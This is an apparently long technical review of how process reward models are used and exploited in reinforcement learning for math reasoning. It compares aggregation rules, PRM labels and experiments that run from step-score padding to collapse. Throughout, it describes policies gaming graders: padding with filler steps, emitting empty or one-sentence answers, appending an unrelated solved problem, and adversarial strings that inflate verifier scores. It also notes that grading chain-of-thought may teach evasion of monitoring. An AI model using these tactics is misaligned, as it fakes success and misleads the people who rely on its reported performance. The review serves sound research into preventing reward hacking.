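A weakness of this argument is that step scores needn't discourage recovery. A value function would reward the check that exposed the error, because that step raises the chance of success again. Step scores do discourage the original mistake, so a policy that makes fewer mistakes in training gets less practice at fixing them. The hypothesis comes without an experiment to show whether this loss of practice outweighs the benefit of fewer mistakes.

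DeepSeek's researchers doubt that a model can judge intermediate steps accurately, so a more accurate PRM would partly answer their objection. It wouldn't answer the argument in *Kimi k1.5*, which applies even to a perfect value function.

### What it takes to check answers

Both companies use learned judges to some extent. The same answer can be written in different ways, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2), and a simple program might reject one. Moonshot's researchers therefore trained a model to compare each response with a reference answer. In their manual spot checks, a version that returned only a score was right about 84.4% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a version that reasoned before judging. They used the second version in training.

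In the supplement, DeepSeek's researchers say that two kinds of reward resisted hacking in their work. One is rules, and the other is language models that compare an answer with a known one. They say the second kind works best for short, well-defined answers and doesn't extend well to open-ended writing. In reasoning tasks, the two companies avoid learned judges that have no reference answer. A PRM judges every step without one, since answer keys don't normally cover intermediate work.

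A policy can exploit answer checks too, mainly by guessing. Moonshot's researchers excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions because a response can pass the check on these with faulty reasoning. They also asked a model to guess the answers to general questions without any reasoning, and removed a question if any of eight guesses was right. Many coding problems had no test cases, so the researchers generated tests automatically and kept only those that agreed with known solutions. They added 323 of the 1,000 contest problems they sampled to the training set.

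Responses can also become too long when the reward is a checked answer. *Kimi k1.5* reports that response length increased significantly during training, which improved accuracy but made the model expensive to run. The researchers added a length reward based on

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

where the shortest and longest are taken from the responses to the same problem. A correct response gets λ, so the bonus ranges from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response gets λ only if it is negative. Growing length is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that a policy is exploiting a PRM.

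Another limit is that the policy must already get some answers right. If all 16 responses to a question earn the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek's early runs with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. The researchers blame the models' limited capacity, since their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. But training raised another small model, Qwen2-Math-7B, to 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%.

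### A safety reason against grading the reasoning

OpenAI now gives a safety reason for keeping graders away from a model's reasoning, although early researchers saw safety as an argument for step rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring of it. A PRM used as a reward would break this rule because it scores the reasoning steps. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, however, some graders did see the reasoning while OpenAI was training recent models.

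## The view that the fault lies in adding up step scores

Cheng and colleagues blame reward hacking on the formula that turns step scores into a return, whereas DeepSeek's researchers blamed learned rewards in general. When reranking responses, people usually judge each one by its lowest or last step score, but reinforcement learning adds the step scores up. The policy is therefore trained on a different objective from the one used to show that the PRM was good.

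If this view is right, developers can fix the problem by keeping the PRM and changing only the formula that combines step scores. Results from several groups that have tried this suggest that summing causes the fastest and most obvious failures, but that other formulas can fail too.

### What a sum rewards and a minimum doesn't

Adding a constant c to every step score raises each response's minimum and last score by c, so ranking responses by either one gives the same order as before. The return (with γ = 1) rises by c times the number of steps, so long responses gain more than short ones. A reranker only needs scores in the right order, but a summed reward also depends on where zero lies. If a PRM's scores run from 0 to 1, a useless step never lowers the total.

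The scores in these three examples are invented. Answer A is a sound solution in four steps, scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Answer B is A followed by twenty filler steps, scored 0.2 each. Answer C is one empty opening sentence, which the PRM scores at 0.99 because it contains no mistake.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.3 | 7.3 | 0.99 | B |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.99 | C |
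| Last score | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.99 | C |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.99 | C |

A policy trained on the sum would learn to pad its answers. The minimum ranks A above B, but it ranks C above both. This rarely matters in reranking, because the fixed policy hardly ever writes C, but a policy in training can learn to write it.

Subtracting a constant from every PRM step score can correct the ranking of these three answers. With a constant between 0.2 and 0.77, each filler step would lower B's total, and A would come first. A larger constant would take too much from A's steps, and C would come first. The right constant depends on the scores that useful and useless steps get, which change as the policy changes.

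### Filler steps in a PPO run

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw a policy learn to write something like answer B. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model from Alibaba, with PPO and tested it on MATH. The reward was 5 for a correct final answer plus the PRM's score for every step, minus a penalty for drift. They trained the PRM on hard rollout labels, as in MATH-SHEPHERD.

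The responses grew longer and split into many more steps. One published example answers a question about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It opens with "Understand pattern", which scores 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scores 0.97, though neither contains any mathematics. By the end, the steps are single words or emojis and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, the response must have had more than 140 steps. Even at 0.2 each, 25 filler steps add as much to the return as a correct answer.

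Accuracy fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, while training on checked answers alone raised it to 30.6%.

Wang and colleagues' policies improved under PPO with a similar PRM, and the tight limit on response length probably protected them. The drift penalty is unlikely to have done so, since its coefficient was smaller than the 0.1 that Gao and colleagues used.

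### Two ways to bound the return

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

r′_k = min(r_k − η, 0)

A step can then lose reward but never gain it. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a response with K steps,

r′_k = r_k − r_{k+1} for k < K − 1, r′_{K−1} = r_{K−1}, and r′_K = 0.

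The last step gets no PRM reward because the answer check already covers it. When the algorithm adds up the PRM rewards from step k onwards, the intermediate scores cancel and only r_k is left. Each step before the last gets credit for its own score and none for the scores of later steps, as if the discount factor for PRM rewards were zero.

With η = 0.7, Clip gives A a total of 0, B a total of −10 and C a total of 0. Delta gives the steps of A rewards of 0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 0.9. B also gets 0.9, and C gets 0 because its only step is also its last. Clip therefore removes the advantage of padding but scores A and C equally, while Delta scores A and B equally. C would also beat A under Delta if the policy split the empty sentence into two steps scored 0.99 each, because the first would earn 0.99. The answer check has to rule out C under either method.

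The two rules also spread blame across steps differently. The next table shows the returns of several steps of answer B, leaving out the reward for the final answer. In the last column, Clip is applied first and Delta second.

| Step of answer B | Score | Sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 7.3 | −10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 | −10 | 0.7 | 0 |
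| First filler step | 0.2 | 4.0 | −10 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Next-to-last filler step | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Last filler step | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Clip penalizes the sound steps as heavily as the filler that follows them. The combination penalizes almost nothing but the filler, which may be why it did best with greedy decoding, where the policy always writes its most probable next token. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH:

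| Reward | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Checked answer | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Checked answer + ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Checked answer + PRM, after epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Checked answer + normalized PRM, after epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Checked answer + normalized PRM, after epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Checked answer + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
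| Checked answer + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Checked answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The normalized version rescales the scores as DeepSeekMath did, so that an average score becomes zero. This delayed the collapse by a few epochs but didn't stop it. Clip and Delta prevented it through all five epochs, though final accuracy was less than 1.5 points higher than with the answer check alone. On five other Qwen models, the combination changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.7 points relative to the answer check. The experiment is good evidence that summing the scores caused the collapse, but weaker evidence that the PRM improved the policy much once the collapse was prevented.

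Gao and colleagues also tried simpler remedies on a solution they had padded with nonsense steps such as "Step done" or repetitions of existing text. With a fixed penalty per step, padding could still raise the return. Dividing the scores by the number of steps also failed when they repeated the final sentence often enough, because repeating a high-scoring sentence raises the average.

### One PRM as a reranker and as a reward

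Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct test because they used the same PRM for reranking and for training with different formulas. They trained the PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K's human labels. When they used it to select one of 1,024 responses from a DeepSeek model, the selected responses on MATH were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single response. On GSM8K, the figures were 91.6% with the PRM and 89.7% for the majority vote.

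They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this PRM's scores with RLOO. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. A run that added checked answers for a tenth of the problems also collapsed at step 25.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If w is the step with the lowest score in a response of n steps, the return is

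G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w.

The worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led the policy there. Later steps get nothing, since they can't change the minimum.

To use this with existing software, they leave the code that sums rewards alone and transform the scores before it runs:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

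The fraction is a softmax, which gives the lowest-scoring step the largest weight and makes the weights add up to 1. As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum becomes the exact minimum. The paper used T = 0.1, at which the sum is 0.76 for A, 0.20 for B and still 0.99 for C. It also used this transform to score the 1,024 responses in the reranking test, so reranking and training had nearly the same objective.

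One of their training examples shows that a sum can encourage planning over solving, as well as padding. Asked to rotate a complex number around a point, the policy wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of working that contained errors. The PRM, which could give negative scores to wrong steps, scored the planning steps 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. Under the sum, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six steps of working had negative returns, including one that the PRM had scored at 0.90, so the update favoured the planning steps. Under the softmax version (with T = 1), every return was negative and the first wrong step had the lowest.

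With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The averages over five benchmarks were as follows:

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Checked answers only | PRM + checked answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The runs with a PRM also matched the accuracy of the run with checked answers alone on 500 MATH problems, using about 30% as many training steps.

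Most of the combined reward's lead in the first row, where it averages 53.3, comes from one of the five benchmarks. That benchmark, AMC23, has only 40 problems from an American school competition. The combined reward scored 82.5% on it and each of the other two rewards 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. Without AMC23, the three averages in the first row become 45.4, 45.3 and 46.0, and the lead nearly disappears. For the two other policies, the combined reward still leads checked answers alone by more than three points. AIME24, another of the five benchmarks, has only 30 problems.

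Cheng and colleagues also report the score of each run's best checkpoint. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, so each score is the best of several and probably somewhat too high. These scores also don't show what happened to a policy later in its run, which matters most for the policies trained on the PRM alone.

### How policies exploited the PRM under the new formula

The run that used the minimum step score instead of the sum, without any checked answers, broke down at training step 270. The PRM's rating of the responses rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone, and they call it inevitable. Replacing the sum with the minimum delayed reward hacking about tenfold but did not prevent it.

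They describe three patterns of hacking, each with its own cause:

- **Thinking without solving.** The policy lists what one could do and never does it. On a trigonometry problem, it named seven stages of simplification and substituted no numbers. The cause is the sum, as in the rotation example.
- **A single step.** The policy stops writing the blank lines that separate steps, so the PRM sees the whole solution as one step. This happened when the baseline subtracted an average step reward once for every step, which penalized responses with more steps even if their minimum was the same. Spreading the baseline over the maximum response length removed that bias.
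- **No steps at all.** The policy writes "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This is answer C, and it is how runs with the PRM alone ended.

The last pattern arises because the PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that the response ends there. Gadetsky and colleagues reported the much earlier collapse under the minimum too, but with a different PRM, so using the minimum does not guarantee a delay to step 270.

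Checked answers for 10% of the problems were enough to keep the main run stable. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer had begun to appear. Treating these responses as wrong didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition test couldn't detect.

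Repeating a step other than the worst one doesn't change a true minimum, but it can raise the total under the softmax version. If answer A repeated one of its steps scored 0.9 twenty times, its transformed total would rise from 0.76 to 0.85, because the extra steps take weight away from the worst one. The incentive to repeat steps is far weaker than under a sum, since the total can never exceed the highest single score. This incentive may have contributed to the collapse at step 365, though Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the answer check accepting repetitive responses.

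### Using all the scores without adding them

*PRPO* raises another objection, that using the minimum step score discards most of what the PRM provides, because high step scores hardly influence training. Li, Wang and colleagues add in *Step-GRPO* that the lowest score may belong to a detour that did little harm to the solution.

The method in *PRPO* gives every token an advantage with two parts:

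advantage = (r − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome − average outcome of the group)

Here r is the score of the passage that contains the token, without the scores of later steps added to it. The values 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a deduction for long responses.

The method does not add up step scores, so it is a useful test of the claim that summing them is at fault. When its developers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the PRM part alone, the responses still became shorter until only meaningless strings were left. They suggest that below-average scores early in a response make the policy less likely to write that opening, so it seldom reaches the better steps that would have followed. Their proof of this hypothesis is incomplete, and they describe the run in a single sentence.

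A second test suggests that the choice of zero point can cause training to fail. When the developers normalized scores by the current group's average instead of the fixed 0.5, accuracy rose at first, then fell to almost nothing from the sixth epoch. As the policy improves, the average rises, and sound steps that score below it start to get negative advantages.

With both parts of the advantage, the method did about as well as PURE. On 500 MATH problems, the policy based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.0% with the method, 71.4% with PURE (three fewer problems) and 69.8% with GRPO on checked answers. The method was also very sensitive to how responses were divided into passages. It split each response where the policy was least certain of the next token, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 64.4% accuracy this way. Its accuracy was 29.8% when the developers cut responses into equal parts and 2.4% when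 they cut them at random.

The second part of the advantage doesn't always protect against answer C. If the PRM scored the empty sentence at 0.99, the first part would be +1.70. In a group where half the answers are right, the second part subtracts only 1 from a wrong answer's advantage, so the policy would still become more likely to write C.

Li and colleagues turned the step scores into one reward per response and combined it with a check of the answer. They compared the minimum, the mean and the maximum with a weighted average that favours early and high-scoring steps and shrinks as the number of steps grows. Responses kept getting longer with the three simple rules but became shorter with the weighted average. The weighted average also reached the highest accuracy, while the maximum barely improved the policy. Only the weighted average contains a length penalty, so the comparison doesn't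 show that better weighting of the steps made the difference.

### Rewarding progress instead of position

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, question what the PRM should measure in the first place. A policy can get a high score from a value-type PRM just by being in a good position, even if its latest step did nothing. They propose to reward the change in the chance of success:

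A^μ(s_t, a_t) = Q^μ(after the step) − Q^μ(before the step)

Here μ is a second language model, called the prover, and Q^μ is the chance that the prover would finish correctly from a given point. A process advantage verifier is a model trained to predict progress, which is the change in Q^μ that a step produces. If the scores in the worked example were such chances, the first filler step in B would get 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 and each later one would get 0. Progress over a whole response always adds up to the final chance minus the initial one, so extra steps can't push the total above 1.

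The full credit for a step is Q^π + αA^μ, where Q^π is the policy's own expected chance of success, A^μ is the progress measured with a separate prover, and α sets the weight of that progress. The prover has to be separate because training on outcomes already uses the policy's own progress, so adding it again would give no new information. The prover also can't be too strong. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 20% to 40%. A prover that gets four attempts and keeps a correct one goes from 59% to 87%, a gain of 28 points instead of 20. With 32 attempts, it succeeds over 99.9% of the time both before and after the step, so the step appears worthless. In beam search with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32.

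This reward improved both search and reinforcement learning. Beam search with it was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-n reranking with an ORM. In reinforcement learning on MATH, policies based on Gemma 2B and 9B did over 7% better than with outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training. Setlur and colleagues also tested the reward on a toy task, in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. In this task they calculated the chances of success almost exactly, so errors in a learned model could not affect the results. Progress rewards again made training far more efficient, but only with provers of intermediate strength.

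They also trained policies on Q^μ itself rather than on the change in Q^μ. These policies learned to begin their answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and failed to find better solutions. The phrase doesn't change the chance of success, so it would earn no reward for progress, but its Q^μ is high when the prover can solve the problem anyway.

In theory the two rewards should have the same effect, because at any given point in a response they differ by the same amount for every possible next step and so rank those steps identically. This holds only if the algorithm can compare all the possible steps. In practice it samples only a few, and it reinforces a step that earns a high reward even when steps it never tried would have earned more. Subtracting the chance of success before the step removes most of that effect. Setlur and colleagues always combined progress with an outcome reward, so their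 runs don't show whether a policy trained on progress alone would learn to exploit it.

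## The view that the fault lies in what the models have learned to recognise

Replacing the sum delays reward hacking, but policies trained on a PRM alone can still end up writing one step or none. A third explanation is that the PRM itself is at fault, because it learns to respond to signs that usually accompany good reasoning, and these signs become unreliable once a policy is trained to produce them.

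Suppose that half of a policy's responses are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones end with a check of the result. If a PRM scored responses only on whether they had this check, 82% of the responses it selected would be right. That is useful for reranking, but once a policy in training adds a check to every response, the check no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

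If adding up scores were the only fault, training on the minimum or the last score should be safe. If the fault is in what PRMs recognise, training can fail however the scores are combined, and PRMs trained on different labels should fail in different ways. The experiments below mostly fit the second explanation, though a PRM can also be hacked when its judgements are correct.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the claim in *Reward Under Attack*, calling current PRMs "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". They tested Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, an open value-type PRM that comes in 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter sizes, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open correctness-type PRM. They scored a response by its last step with Skywork's PRM and by its lowest-scoring step with Alibaba's, so neither score is a sum over steps.

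### What PRMs respond to in ordinary solutions

Tiwari and colleagues built a benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, by having GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of these ways keep the meaning, and the other four break the logic or the match between problem and solution. GPT-4o then checked the edits, and the researchers reviewed those that changed a score by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7B models.

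| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated problem | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an invented assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
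| Remove the problem | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording a solution hardly changes its score, but edits that break the meaning have very uneven effects. The Qwen PRM's score drops sharply when the numbers in the problem no longer match the solution, but much less when the solution belongs to a different problem.

The appendix averages for unrelated problems fit poorly with the paper's main text. According to the main text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes the mismatch, with changes clustered around −0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly misses it. But the averages show a larger drop for the Qwen PRM. According to an appendix caption, the Qwen PRM also misses invented assumptions, although its average drop for them is 0.78. The finding that the two PRMs miss different errors is therefore less secure than the finding that both ignore wording.

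It is also debatable whether the last four edits should all lower the score. A sound derivation doesn't become wrong when the problem is missing, and the published example of an invented assumption leaves the rest of the step unchanged.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, studied the same question by hiding parts of each step from the reward model. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write every step as a plan in words followed by a calculation. They used MCTS to find pairs of better and worse steps, then trained several value-type reward models on different parts of the text. Each one guided a search by choosing among five candidates for every step. These are the results for reward models built on a DeepSeek mathematics model:

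| What the reward model sees | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All words and calculations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| All calculations, no words | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| Latest calculation only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| Earlier steps and the next plan, without its calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing the words made no significant difference. A reward model given no prose can't be detecting fluency, so these models must have learned something about the mathematics. They also did better when given the earlier calculations as well as the latest one, which suggests that they can judge whether a step follows from what came before.

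The last row fits the fluency claim better. A reward model that had to judge plans from their wording gave almost no help. If PRMs generally judge plans poorly, a policy could avoid effective checking by planning and never calculating, as one of Cheng and colleagues' policies did. But a reward model built on Qwen2-7B gained 3.3 points on GSM8K from plans alone. Ma and colleagues also retrained the reward model for each row, so their results show that it can work without the words, but not that a PRM trained on the full text ignores them. They tested only search and did not train a policy on the scores.

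### Searching for text that raises the score

Ordinary solutions may not reveal a weakness that an optimizer would find. Tiwari and colleagues therefore took eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems and used an automatic search to find a short string of tokens that raised the solutions' average score.

Adding the string raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average from 0.237 to 0.954. It also raised the average from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems that the search had not used. The string had much less effect on the larger Skywork PRM, whose average rose only from 0.287 to 0.352.

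The Qwen PRM resisted the attack, and its average fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with the longest string. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the minimum rule, since raising one step's score tends to lower another's. But a search that ends below its starting point may have been a poor search, so the result doesn't prove that no effective string exists.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, did find readable text that raises the Qwen PRM's scores. They started from correct solutions to GSM8K problems and looked for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the overall score. They used a quality-diversity search, which keeps the most successful edit of each kind instead of only the best overall. The search covered edits of five sizes and five kinds, including adding confident conclusions and steps that only appear to verify the answer.

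The result depended heavily on the aggregation rule. On 107 problems, the search found 44 successful edits when the mean step score was used, with a largest gain of 0.294. With the minimum, it found one. Nearly all the successful edits were padding, which Gao and colleagues had already found can raise a mean. If a response has k steps with mean score r̄, adding m steps with mean score ū changes its mean by

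m / (k + m) × (ū − r̄).

Suppose a correct solution has four steps scored 0.8 each. Changing the final number lowers the last score to 0.4 and the mean to 0.7. Adding four steps scored 0.95 each then raises the mean to 0.825, above the original 0.8, while the minimum stays at 0.4.

Shihab and Afrin first thought that the padding had to be deceptive. They then ran a control in which the padding had no content, and found 47 successful edits, all of them padding. This weakens the idea that the PRM's scores rose because the padding looked like careful checking. The PRM gave high scores to harmless steps, and averaging the step scores hid an error elsewhere.

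Counting every tiny gain as a success also makes the search overstate the practical danger. On GSM8K, the search found an edit that raised the mean score for 16.8% of problems, but the gain exceeded 0.1 for only 3.7%. With another open PRM, from the RLHFlow project, it found hundreds of successes but no gain above 0.005. On harder problems from MATH, the Qwen PRM's minimum score rose in 19 cases, but never by more than 0.02.

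Shihab and Afrin then fine-tuned the Qwen PRM on the successful edits. On 54 new problems, the number that a fresh search could exploit fell from eight to between two and four, depending on the run. The largest gain fell less, from 0.333 to about 0.2. Edits from random search worked at least as well for this repair as edits from the quality-diversity search. The researchers did not train a policy on either version of the PRM, so it is unknown whether the repair would prevent reward hacking in training.

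### Training a policy on these PRMs

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM providing the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never went above 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy now answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

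To test how much of the gain with the Skywork PRM came from style, they rephrased the trained policy's responses to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the policy had learned to reason better, rephrasing should have made little difference.

| Responses to AIME 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

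Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing took away 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style.

This is their best evidence that the signs are reliable on ordinary text but not under optimization. In the benchmark, rephrasing lowered the Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.17 here. The policy seems to have found wording that affected the score far more than the wording of ordinary solutions does. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark used the 7B version of the PRM and the training run used the 1.5B version.

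The remaining 57% of the gain persisted after rephrasing, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute it to content. It can't reflect much real progress, because the policy's accuracy improved so little on its training problems. Some of it may come from other aspects of style, such as layout or the order of claims, which rephrasing would probably not change.

The Qwen PRM resisted the token search but failed faster in training than the Skywork PRM. The token search had to keep the flawed solution in the text, so the solution's worst step kept the minimum step score low. During training, the policy could leave the solution out. A PRM's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to how it will hold up when a policy can write anything.

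The collapse with the Qwen PRM is also weak evidence for the fluency claim. The policy's one sentence, like answer C in the padding example, contains no mistake, so more accurate judgements of correctness would not have prevented the collapse. The Skywork PRM, however, did make an error of recognition. It is meant to estimate the chance of success, but it gave scores above 0.8 to responses that almost never succeeded.

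The experiment was a hard test for any reward because a 1.5B policy can solve very few AIME problems. Its accuracy might have stayed low even if it had been rewarded for checked answers, and the paper reports no such run for comparison. The results show that the PRM's score could rise while accuracy stayed flat, but they don't show that a better reward would have taught the policy more. AIME solutions may also be too hard for a 1.5B PRM to check, which would make it rely more on surface features than it would on easier problems. With only two PRMs tested in training, it is hard to say how typical these failures are.

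### The same PRM with different labels

Gadetsky and colleagues test more cleanly whether the fault lies in what a PRM has learned. Their supervised and unsupervised PRMs share a base model, architecture and set of responses, but differ in their labels and training procedure.

The unsupervised PRM gets its training signal from an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The method works like this:

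1. Take a response from PRM800K without its human labels and guess that the first error is at step j.
2. Write a plus sign after each step before j and a minus sign after step j.
3. Have the language model calculate how probable each sign is, given the text before it.
4. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities to score the guess.
5. Train the PRM by reinforcement learning to propose error positions that score well.

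In symbols, the score of a guess is

S(j) = log p⁻_j + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺_t,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus. For response B in the algebra example, suppose that the probabilities of a plus after its three steps are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The guess that step 2 is the first error has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The guess that there is no error has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.05.

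The researchers scored about 13 responses together in one long text, so that the model could use the earlier ones as examples. This created a new reward hacking problem, because the joint score could become very high if every response got the same label, such as "no error", regardless of its content. They added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the guesses in a batch are at the first step or "no error".

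The unsupervised PRM has an average F1 of 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same language model judging each response separately. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels scores 56.5, though they started from a different model. The unsupervised PRM's advantage in training is therefore unlikely to come from being better at finding errors.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies on each PRM's scores alone, using PURE's version of the minimum. A full run lasted 532 iterations, and they repeated each run with three random seeds.

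| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed in under 50 iterations | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed around iteration 30 | Collapsed around iteration 100 |

The policies that didn't collapse also improved. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training on the unsupervised PRM, compared with 43.2% after training on checked answers.

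Policies that hacked the supervised PRM wrote empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Adding checked answers for 10% of the problems, which had kept Cheng and colleagues' main run stable, didn't prevent this for any of the three policies. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the collapse even came earlier in one run.

When Qwen2.5-7B hacked the unsupervised PRM, it wrote one correct opening step and stopped. Asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that the absolute value gives two cases, listed them and solved neither. The PRM scored this at 0.99. As with the Qwen PRM in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the PRM's judgement of the step was correct, but the reward didn't require the policy to finish the solution.

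To find out whether the labels or the training procedure made the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues used the unsupervised PRM to label the steps in PRM800K and trained a third PRM on these labels with the ordinary supervised method. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on this PRM's scores, it no longer collapsed into empty responses. It still hacked the reward by writing a whole solution as a single long step, although the answer in the published example is correct.

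This is good evidence that the labels largely determine how a policy hacks a PRM, as the recognition view predicts. It is weaker evidence about how long a PRM will last before a policy hacks it, because the researchers tried the swapped labels only with Qwen2.5-7B, the one policy that also hacked the unsupervised PRM. They don't identify what in the human labels leads a PRM to reward an empty response, but they suggest that ordinary training on those labels may make the PRM overfit to patterns in how people labelled the data.

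### PRMs that reason before they score

If PRMs fail because they judge by surface features, making them reason about each step might help. A generative PRM writes its verdicts as text, often with an explanation before each one, instead of returning only a number.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such PRMs without human labels or known answers. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times, took a majority vote on each step, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the checks that matched the vote. One version of the smaller model gives only verdicts, and another writes an explanation before each verdict.

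They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The reward was 1 if the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution was positive and 0 otherwise. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Checked answers | 43.9% |
| Generative PRM, verdicts only | 44.1% |
| Generative PRM with explanations | 47.4% |

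The explanations helped, and the policy did better than with checked answers. But this reward is closer to an ORM that checks the steps before giving a score than to a reward for each step. The successful runs also had strict format rules that gave zero reward to any response with more than one final answer or with text after the answer.

Without those rules, the policy learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to the end of its response. The PRM scored that problem instead of the real one, so the reward was perfect while accuracy fell to nearly zero.

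Policies also exploited rewards that used the PRM's verdicts on individual steps. In one version, the share of steps that the PRM marked correct made up 40% of the reward, so the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps. If one step in four is wrong, that part of the reward is 0.30. If the policy splits the correct steps until only one in twenty is wrong, it rises to 0.38. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the policy put its whole solution into one step.

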